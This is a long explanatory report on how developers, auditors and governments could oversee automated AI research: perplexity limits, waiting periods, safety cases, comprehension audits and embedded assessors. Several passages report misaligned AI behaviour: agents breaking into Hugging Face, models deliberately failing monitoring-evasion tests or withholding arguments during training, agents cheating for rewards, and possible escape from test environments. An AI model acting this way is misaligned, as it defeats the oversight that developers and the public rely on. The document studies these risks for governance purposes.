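OpenAI's proposals of November 2026 are an attempt to find a line that every developer could measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by Pachocki and published on November 22, argues for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Pachocki reports its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

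Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A lower log-perplexity is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of 40% has a log-perplexity of about 0.92, and one that always gives it 50% has about 0.69.

Small improvements have brought large changes in ability, according to Pachocki's figures:

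| Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability for the right token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Pachocki worries that research on pre-training could change as suddenly as mathematics did. As soon as 2027, models might find many improvements that people had missed, and progress on alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up. Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before they exceed it. One possible condition is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

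On November 30 OpenAI explained that it wants to limit how far AI surpasses people because even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. OpenAI gave no number for any limit.

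Perplexity is poorly suited to a limit defined relative to people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people predict the next token worse than even a small version of GPT-3, so AI passed people on this measure years ago. Someone would still have to decide what perplexity would put AI too far ahead.

Pachocki acknowledges several other weaknesses. Developers test on different text, and OpenAI's published figures come from tests on its internal code. No model can reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible score, so near that limit a tiny improvement might mean a big jump in ability. Most importantly, teaching a model to reason in writing makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

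### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but thought perplexity could not contain the risk on its own, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing it. IT之家 gives the figures:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
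| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. OpenAI's own example of a generational improvement, the step from o1 to o3, barely changed this measure. If that step still counted as one generation, the fall from 0.902 to 0.76 would amount to dozens of generations in less than two years, and OpenAI would already have passed its Critical pace. On the capabilities index, however, the company's progress has hardly sped up since 2024. Until OpenAI says which measure it means, one could conclude either that it has passed the Critical threshold or that it has not.

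Kaplan also warned that developers could game a limit on perplexity by relying more on reinforcement learning, which can teach agents to chase rewards by cheating. This is a serious objection to using perplexity alone, but Pachocki proposed combining it with other measurements. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that progress for GPT-4 and its successors up to GPT-5.2 came almost entirely from training after pre-training. Since then, pre-training has improved quickly again, and perplexity may be better at tracking that kind of progress.

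Kaplan would instead combine benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors inside each company. The evasion tests measure the danger most directly, but they are also the easiest for a model to fail on purpose if it recognises the test and would benefit from looking less capable.

### Waiting periods and caps on computing power

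Kaplan also proposed a delay before a developer uses a new model to build its successors. Anthropic had already adopted a short one. According to The Straits Times, Amodei announced on November 30 that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future models. He recommended 60 to 90 days and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

Requiring each model to wait before helping to build the next limits how quickly generations can follow one another, even if everything else becomes almost instantaneous. A 90-day wait allows about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait allows 26. OpenAI's Critical pace is one generation every four weeks, or 13 a year, so Anthropic's current 14-day rule would permit twice that.

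The rule delays research little as long as progress is slower, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one did, a 14-day wait delays the work by less than five days and a 90-day wait delays it by 30. The delay grows when the new model is a much bigger improvement, which is also when people most need time to test it.

Eli Lifland and colleagues (2026) propose caps on computing power as well as a delay before a new model may do AI research. Officials can count chips more easily than judge intelligence, but a cap on training compute would have to be low. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a developer can do six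 times as much with the same number of operations a year later.

A delay does not loosen in that way, but someone has to define what the new model is allowed to do during it. The delay will slow research very little if the model can fix bugs in the training code or help researchers interpret their results, but if all use is banned, staff cannot use the model for the safety work that the delay is meant to make time for.

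## What evidence should permit the work to continue

When a model crosses a capability threshold, somebody has to decide what evidence would justify continuing to use it for research. That decision depends heavily on whether the developer must show that the work is safe enough or others must show that it is dangerous.

### The burden of proof

US drug law once left it to others to show that a medicine was dangerous. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine made with a toxic solvent, and more than 100 people died. The company had not tested the medicine for safety, and the law did not require it to. The next year, Congress required drug companies to provide evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

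The same choice can decide the outcome for AI research. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

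METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey was weak evidence. The lowest possible answer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer, but after Anthropic contacted them, four chose the lowest answer and one never answered directly. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. If agents did everything except choose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously.

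METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had run its own tests, and the model had been public for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic would therefore probably have failed under a rule that required its own report to prove safety, though it would have passed under one that required others to prove danger.

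The developer should carry the burden of proof whenever the work could do lasting harm, because the developer has most of the evidence. If only its staff have used a model, there is no record of public use to reassure anyone else. Outsiders also can't read the agents' logs, so if they had to prove danger, the developer could continue the work simply by withholding evidence. The main argument against this is that no amount of testing can prove an agent harmless, and a strict enough rule would block all automated research, including research on safety.

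A reasonable compromise is to demand more evidence as the possible damage grows. A developer might need only a secure test environment and an ordinary review before agents train small, isolated models, but it should need a full argument that the work is safe enough before they help build a successor. Anthropic used to have a rule like this, which applied once a model crossed the company's threshold for automated research. It required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explained how the company had reduced them. GovAI considers the risk reports and roadmap that Anthropic introduced in February 2026 valuable for transparency, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

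### Safety cases

Such an argument usually takes the form of a safety case, which sets out the evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Google DeepMind (2025) allows general release only after an internal governance body has approved the safety case.

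The stated use matters because an agent can be safe enough for one job and far too dangerous for another. Suppose a developer wants agents to spend three months choosing training data for the forgetful chatbot. They would work without internet access and train only small models, and a person would have to approve the data before it went into a big one. The main claim is that no agent will escape this environment and no seriously harmful data will reach a big model. A simple safety case might support it like this:

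| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agents cannot reach outside systems | Hired attackers, given the agents' access, fail to get out | The agents find a route that the attackers missed |
| Monitors catch cheating | They catch nearly all staged attempts | Real cheating is less obvious |
| Reviewers reject harmful data | They find most of the faults that colleagues planted | Nobody thought to plant the kind of fault that occurs |
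| The company can undo a mistake | In a drill, staff trace the data and retrain the model without it | Other models have already learned from the faulty one |

The third claim is the weakest. Engineers can test the environment by attacking it, but reviewers have to recognise a side effect that nobody has described. They might miss conversations that teach the chatbot to obey withdrawn instructions, even if they found every planted error. The developer could look for better evidence or narrow the stated use. If the agents' data never went into a big model, the case would not need the third claim.

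Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, attempt the much harder task of making a safety case for research agents that are slightly better than people. One copy of the model gives staff advice but can't run code. Another does research in an offline data centre. Staff send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take people one or two weeks, and it returns something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre so the agent can't build up a plan over many sessions.

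The developer would train the model through debate, in which one AI system argues for an answer, another challenges the argument, and people judge. If the rules are right, honesty is the winning strategy. The safety case then depends on four claims:

1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play.
2. A model that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small, known share of cases.
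3. Further training during use stops that share from growing beyond a set limit.
4. Mistakes at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim may be the hardest to establish. A model could deliberately avoid some strong arguments during training so that training never reinforces them, and nobody has a reliable way to rule this out. Buhl and colleagues do not think a developer could turn their sketch into a strong argument with the techniques available in 2025. The fourth claim is also hard to establish for research agents, because resetting the data centre does not undo the effects of a false result that staff have already used.

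Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. Many amount to saying that a model is safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but the main reason to trust an aircraft is that they reduced its dangers at every stage of design. Without that history, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without real scrutiny. This criticism applies especially well to research agents, because their most important effects may come during development. The developer should start the safety case before the agents start work, and revise it whenever the agents get a stronger model or new tools.

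Ryan Greenblatt argues that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout a system's life. Both would presumably object to a polished argument that a developer wrote after it had already decided what to do.

AI makes safety cases much easier to produce. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but an AI-written one may look coherent even when nobody understands the system. They propose that whoever makes the decision should also submit a personal statement of understanding. Tests would check whether that person can explain the safety case, reason with it, predict what would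 happen in new circumstances, challenge it, and revise it. The person would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

Barrett and colleagues designed such tests for a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, but nobody has taken them yet. The tests would be for the person who approves the work, whereas Bodkin and colleagues want to examine the people who did it.

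### Comprehension audits

A comprehension audit is an independent examination of whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Bodkin and colleagues proposed the idea in October 2026, and no AI company has tried it.

Each audit covers one "contribution", such as a new dataset, a change to the training process, or an experiment and its conclusions. A single contribution could involve hundreds of agents. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much AI did. The process has six stages:

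1. **Onboarding.** Auditors as expert as the company's own specialists learn its systems and methods.
2. **Monitoring.** They follow experiments, code changes and upcoming releases, and look for warning signs such as a team producing much more code with fewer review comments.
3. **Selection.** They choose which contributions to audit, some for their importance or because of warning signs and others at random.
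4. **Audit.** They study the contribution without alerting the team, then call a meeting at short notice and grade what they hear.
5. **Response.** The team can ask for corrections or appeal, and must fix any serious gaps.
6. **Strategic updates.** The auditors report trends across the company and improve their own methods.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. The auditors want to know what people understood when they approved the work, so contributors must say if an answer relies on something they learned later.

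Bodkin and colleagues set three depths of understanding, which would apply to the chatbot project roughly as follows:

| Depth | What it covers | A question about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and why people made the choices they did | How did the agent select the conversations, and what does its code do with incomplete ones? |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results | Did any other scores fall when memory improved? |
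| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour | Why do these conversations help the chatbot remember? |

The team could pass without answering the last question, since nobody in the field may know.

Auditors give one of three grades. A team passes if somebody can adequately answer questions about everything the auditors examine, at the required depth, although small gaps are acceptable. It passes conditionally, with a deadline for improvement, if a larger gap is in a less important part or exists because an expert recently left. It fails if it has even one critical gap or a pattern of poor answers about an important part.

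After a failure, the team must stop developing that contribution, and the company must pause the release of anything that depends on it. This includes systems for internal use, so a failed audit of the chatbot's training data could delay the next big model. Unrelated work continues. The restrictions stay in force during an appeal and end only when the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. If a unit fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, it loses permission to release anything and the company must withdraw the affected releases. If a team misses the meeting, the same restrictions apply until the meeting takes place.

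Bodkin and colleagues give an invented example of what an audit might find. A team has built software that runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best model to other teams. The team's leader describes the design well and says that the software excludes any run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see the code that does this, a colleague finds that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore beat finished ones on tests it never took, and nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, although people had reviewed every code change and all the routine tests had passed.

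### How many audits are enough

Auditors can't examine everything, so they need to know how many audits would probably reveal a widespread problem. Let f be the failure rate, meaning the share of contributions that would fail an audit. A contribution chosen at random passes with probability 1 − f, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If the auditors want a chance d of finding at least one failure, they need

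(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 1 − d

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f), rounded up

With a failure rate of 25% and a desired chance of 99%, the formula gives 16.01, so the auditors need 17 audits. Lower failure rates require many more:

| Failure rate | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
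| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

Random audits are therefore a good way to discover that a company is losing track of its research in general, but they are unlikely to find a single dangerous gap. Even 17 passes in a row would be only moderately reassuring, because if a tenth of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits would still have a 17% chance of missing them all. Bodkin and colleagues accept that auditors must rely more on warning signs when failures are rare.

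The formula assumes that the auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognise it only 70% of the time, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 17.5%, and they need 24 audits instead of 17.

It also assumes that failures are independent, but a team that has lost track of one project has probably lost track of others. Suppose that 5 of a company's 20 teams no longer understand any of their work. If the auditors examine one contribution from each of 17 teams, they are certain to find at least two failures, because only 15 teams can pass. If they instead examine four contributions from each of four randomly chosen teams, they do almost as much work but have a 28% chance of missing the problem. Bodkin and colleagues suggest sampling across the company's units, which would help a great deal.

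### Would the audits work?

The most obvious objection is the time audits would take. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would occupy two full-time auditors for about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours, and take another 150 hours from the company's staff. This excludes onboarding and arranging access. At the same rate, 90 audits a quarter would need about eight full-time auditors, and few people have the necessary expertise. The staff time is trivial for a leading AI company. Delays after a failure could cost it far more, but if an audit could never delay anything, people would have little reason to keep up with what their agents are doing.

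People could also cram. Bodkin and colleagues would use short notice and follow-up questions to expose this, and would have auditors check old records for signs that people understood the work at the time. They would also forbid managers from punishing anyone for a poor result, so that staff have less reason to cheat. This might not be enough if a failure would delay a product worth billions of dollars. Cramming can be useful, since a team that studies its work before a meeting may find a fault, but it would make the company's other projects, which nobody studied, look better understood than they are.

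The most important objection is that people can understand a change and still miss its fault. Bodkin and colleagues give an example. An engineer sees one score swing by six points, reruns the test with a different random seed on another machine, gets a normal result and reports only the second result. The engineer admits to the auditors that the cause is still unknown and can't justify leaving out the first result. The team still passes the audit because the engineer knows what happened and what remains unexplained, and the auditors only recommend more careful analysis.

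Bodkin and colleagues reply that audits should measure only understanding. If people could fail for errors of scientific judgement, a failure would no longer clearly show that they were losing track of the work, and they would have more reason to hide mistakes. This is a sensible design, but it limits how much a pass can prove. A pass should lower an assessor's estimate of the chance of a fault only if there is evidence that teams that pass let fewer faults through.

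A pilot could start to provide that evidence. Bodkin and colleagues propose one in which failing the audit would not restrict any work, and two auditors would grade separately to see whether they agree at least 90% of the time. They acknowledge that if the auditors found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too easy. Auditing a few people on work they had not done would help, because if they passed, the audit would clearly be too easy.

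### Testing whether oversight catches faults

Two of the fourteen metrics from Chan and colleagues measure more directly whether a company's oversight works. One is a planned test in which staff instruct an AI system to interfere with research in an isolated copy of the company's research environment, then count how often the usual safeguards catch it. By the same sampling formula, a company that catches all of 29 staged attempts can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 90% of similar ones.

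The word "similar" matters because real interference may take other forms, and an isolated copy may differ from the real environment in ways that affect the result. Bodkin and colleagues add that the test, as Chan and colleagues describe it, emphasises automated safeguards more than people's understanding.

The other check is a review of past defects. The company takes a random sample of AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. For each item, it records who or what reviewed it, which defects later came to light, how serious they were, and how long they took to find. If work that people reviewed carefully had as many serious defects as work they skimmed, careful review may be achieving little. The same result could also occur because people gave the riskiest work the most attention, so it would be better to assign some careful reviews at random.

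Reviewing real work avoids the artificiality of a staged test, but some defects are hard to identify. Bugs in code are fairly easy to define, whereas a faulty research conclusion may go unnoticed for years, and experts may disagree about whether it is faulty. Chan and colleagues expect such reviews to take companies more effort than any of their other oversight measures.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither check sets a level at which a company must stop. A safety case could supply one. If the case for the chatbot project relies on reviewers catching 80% of harmful data, and a planned test shows that they catch only 60%, the argument no longer holds. The agents should then stop supplying data for big models until the developer has improved the reviews or found another safeguard.

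### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had to decide which work could continue. It stopped its most advanced models from running on research clusters in any job where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each job. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

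The two-week pause in reinforcement learning did not stop all research. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as a pause in some aspects of training. Even Astra-class models kept running, but most of the computing power for their reinforcement learning between July 20 and August 6 went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer so that it could see how models behaved in smaller runs, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. This order was sensible because a problem in a small run is easier to fix and probably less dangerous. But OpenAI did not say in its August announcement what results would be good enough, so outsiders had no standard for judging a decision to restart.

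OpenAI was more specific about alarms. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The restrictions on Astra from August 7 show what happens to computing power during a partial pause. A 17.2% rise in the allocation to other models offset about 85% of the 59.2% drop for Astra-class models, OpenAI found. If A is the amount that Astra-class models used beforehand and M is the amount that other models used, then

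0.172 × M = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so M was about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the computing power, and the total fell by only about 2%.

The restrictions still set OpenAI back, because the work researchers did instead of using Astra was probably less valuable. Engineers also had to rebuild the research environments. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It might also lose customers if it paused for longer. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy organisation, warned that if OpenAI keeps slowing down alone it could be "replaced by Anthropic", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

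How much the restrictions reduced risk at OpenAI depends on how dangerous the other models were. If the same amount of computing power is one-tenth as risky when other models use it as when Astra does, the shift to those models cut total risk by about 42%, before counting the benefit of the more secure environments. If the other models were just as risky, the shift cut total risk by only 2%. Restricting one model can therefore work well against a danger specific to that model, such as Astra's hacking ability, but it is a poor way to slow AI research as a whole.

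The figures cover one week and one kind of training, so a longer or broader pause might have a different effect. OpenAI concluded that computing power will naturally move to other uses when new controls arrive, and that debates about the pace of AI should consider what those uses are. A developer could choose them before a pause begins, for example by reserving the freed computing power for safety research. OpenAI did something related when it gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the new environments. Without such a plan, researchers will use the freed computing power for whatever the pause still allows, which could include making other models better at AI research.

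## Who should make the judgement

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI decided by itself what to pause, what to restart and when, without needing outside approval. Developers make almost all decisions about automated research this way, although some of them say they shouldn't. Writing as OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026) objects in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that leading developers "largely set their own rules" and calls for democratically accountable standards instead.

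### Honest but biased

A developer that automates its research keeps much of the benefit, while most of the harm would fall on other people, so the risk at which expected harm outweighs expected benefit can be much higher for the developer than for society as a whole. This difference can affect an assessment even when everyone is honest, because when there is little evidence, the estimate depends on the judgement of people who often own shares in the company.

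Suppose three analysts honestly put the chance of a fault at 0.05%, 0.3% and 1%. The highest figure would delay a valuable project, so a manager asks that analyst to double-check, and the analyst finds a few overcautious assumptions. Nobody asks the analyst with the lowest figure to look for careless assumptions. Each step is reasonable, but the company's estimate falls. Anthropic's February survey may have been skewed in the same way, since most of the employees who gave worrying answers changed them after the company contacted them.

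Competition adds to the pressure. In Mint's 2024 article *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research warned that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" about cutting safety work short to keep up with competitors.

Even unbiased developers would go ahead too often if each decided alone. Suppose five developers independently assess the same dangerous project, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. A developer can't prevent it by being careful, because the least careful developer can still go ahead.

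### Why neither company slows down

An example with invented numbers shows how competition can lead two companies to race even though both understand the risk and would do better if neither raced. Their customers are worth 20 units in total. If both companies move at the same speed, each gets 10. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 16 and the other gets 4. Each company that races also adds a 1% chance of a disaster in which each company would lose 400 units, so each loses 4 units on average for every company that races.

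| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 12 |
| **A races** | A gets 12, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A and B are each 2 units better off racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 10 each. Everyone else would also lose 5,000 units in the disaster, a loss neither company has counted.

A fine of more than 2 units for racing would solve the problem, because each company would then do better by slowing down, whatever the other did. Liability could also work. Racing wins a company 6 units of business but carries a 1% chance of a disaster in which it would lose 400 units. Racing would stop being worthwhile if that loss rose above 600 units, so it would be enough to make each company liable for just over 200 of the 5,000 units of public harm it might cause. But liability is less reliable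 for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has.

Each company could also promise to slow down as long as the other does. Suppose they choose again every three months. A company that secretly races gets 2 units more per round than if both had kept the promise, until its rival notices and starts racing too. After that, each gets 8 units less per round. Over ten rounds, cheating from the start benefits a company only if it stays hidden for more than eight. But near the end, a company gains by cheating even if its rival notices quickly, because the rival has little time left to retaliate. A company that thinks it is one step away from an automated AI researcher may believe it is already in those last rounds.

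Any such promise requires each company to know what the other is doing. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of their research developers have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI have both voluntarily published figures, but the figures measure different things, so neither company could use them to check the other's promise.

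### Leaving it to the developer

Developers know the most about their own experiments and can act within hours. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* gives another reason to leave the decision with them for now. Its author, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, doubts that officials could write standards that improve on what the leading companies already do, and thinks they might make safety worse. More advanced AI will also change which standards are possible and desirable. Ball concedes, though, that the public mostly has to take it on faith that these companies will handle automated research well.

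Ball worries most that nobody checks whether developers keep their own promises. Within a day of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, a campaign group, The Midas Project, accused the company of violating a California law that requires developers to follow their published safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework was ambiguous, and no trusted body existed to settle what it meant, so people argued about it online. Ball compares this to a stock market in which companies publish accounts but nobody audits them.

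Ball proposes that private organisations verify developers' safety claims under federal supervision. They could also report to the government on how automated research affects jobs and national security. No new law would be strictly necessary, because insurers could refuse to cover a developer's legal liability unless it passed verification. Ball, who discloses a small stake in an AI insurance start-up, accepts that the verifiers might grow too close to the industry or that verification might become a formality.

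### Letting outsiders check

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access inside a developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see the unpublished evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

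METR has much more access to Anthropic than the company's other outside evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, another evaluator, is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks and needs approval to publish.

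OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors with narrower assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's description of the others.

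| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control during training, tests and internal use | OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A broader study of monitoring still awaits agreement |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
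| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce can give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its public reports will cover only released models. This limit matters most for automated research, because the models that speed up research the most are often unreleased. Transluce also describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused, which should make it harder for the company to refuse without good reason.

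Interviews are restricted too. Apollo Research can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's Slack. This could be a serious gap, because an outsider reading messages from different OpenAI teams might have connected the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach.

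Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what its assessors investigate. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, after accusing them of mishandling sensitive information, say the assessment's terms make it easy for the company to hide things. Their dismissal may also make other employees wary of talking to assessors. OpenAI denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

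OpenAI told its critics that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but it makes less sense for a finding that research has become too fast to oversee, since the company can't quietly fix that.

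Redactions may also matter more when assessors study the speed of research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were misaligned. It states that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Anthropic redacted METR's October study of research speed much more heavily. Evidence of how a company speeds up its research is a trade secret, so the company may have more reason to redact it than evidence that an agent misbehaved, which may only be embarrassing.

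Both companies choose their own assessors. Companies also choose their financial auditors, and that has sometimes gone badly. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Congress then barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect the auditors. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI, which helps, but no equivalent board inspects AI assessors.

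### Setting binding rules

State laws already cover some research inside AI companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments. Ball describes New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, as very similar and says it also covers internal use. Neither law specifies which safeguards developers must use. A developer could hand all its research to agents without breaking SB 53, as long as it published a plan, followed it and made the required reports.

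Illinois' SB 315 shares core requirements with the other two laws, according to OpenAI, and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Those audits could address Ball's complaint that nobody verifies developers' promises. How much they reveal about automated research depends on whether auditors examine internal use as closely as public releases.

California can also sue after something goes wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta cited 80 incidents that allegedly showed a "loss of control", including the Hugging Face breach.

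The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have those standards to audit against.

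OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June blueprint for federal law, would go further. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests advanced models, would develop ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Leading developers would share their own measurements with CAISI, and independent, CAISI-certified assessors would periodically check these. The assessors would also look at powerful models that developers use internally.

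The blueprint would also require CAISI, once it had the expertise, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Developers would have to report serious incidents involving "deployed models", a phrase that might not have covered the unreleased models that broke into Hugging Face the following month. In September, Lehane proposed that companies also notify anyone whose systems a model breaks into during development or testing.

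In a critique, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that the measures of self-improvement don't exist yet, and that CAISI would develop them together with the companies it was measuring. The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI says this should happen once the federal framework is in place, but Congress can pass a law much faster than CAISI can invent measurements and certify assessors, so the state laws could be gone before the federal system works. The institute also suggests that with only about five leading developers, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently itself.

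Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic proposed a much stricter system, modelled on US aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. But if deployment means public release, the government would still act too late to stop a dangerous model from doing research inside the company.

The US administration objects to strict regulation partly because of China. President Donald Trump said in early November 2026 that guardrails were acceptable if they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The worry resembles the example of the two companies, except that the competitors are countries. A US law could stop American companies from racing one another but couldn't make a Chinese company slow down.

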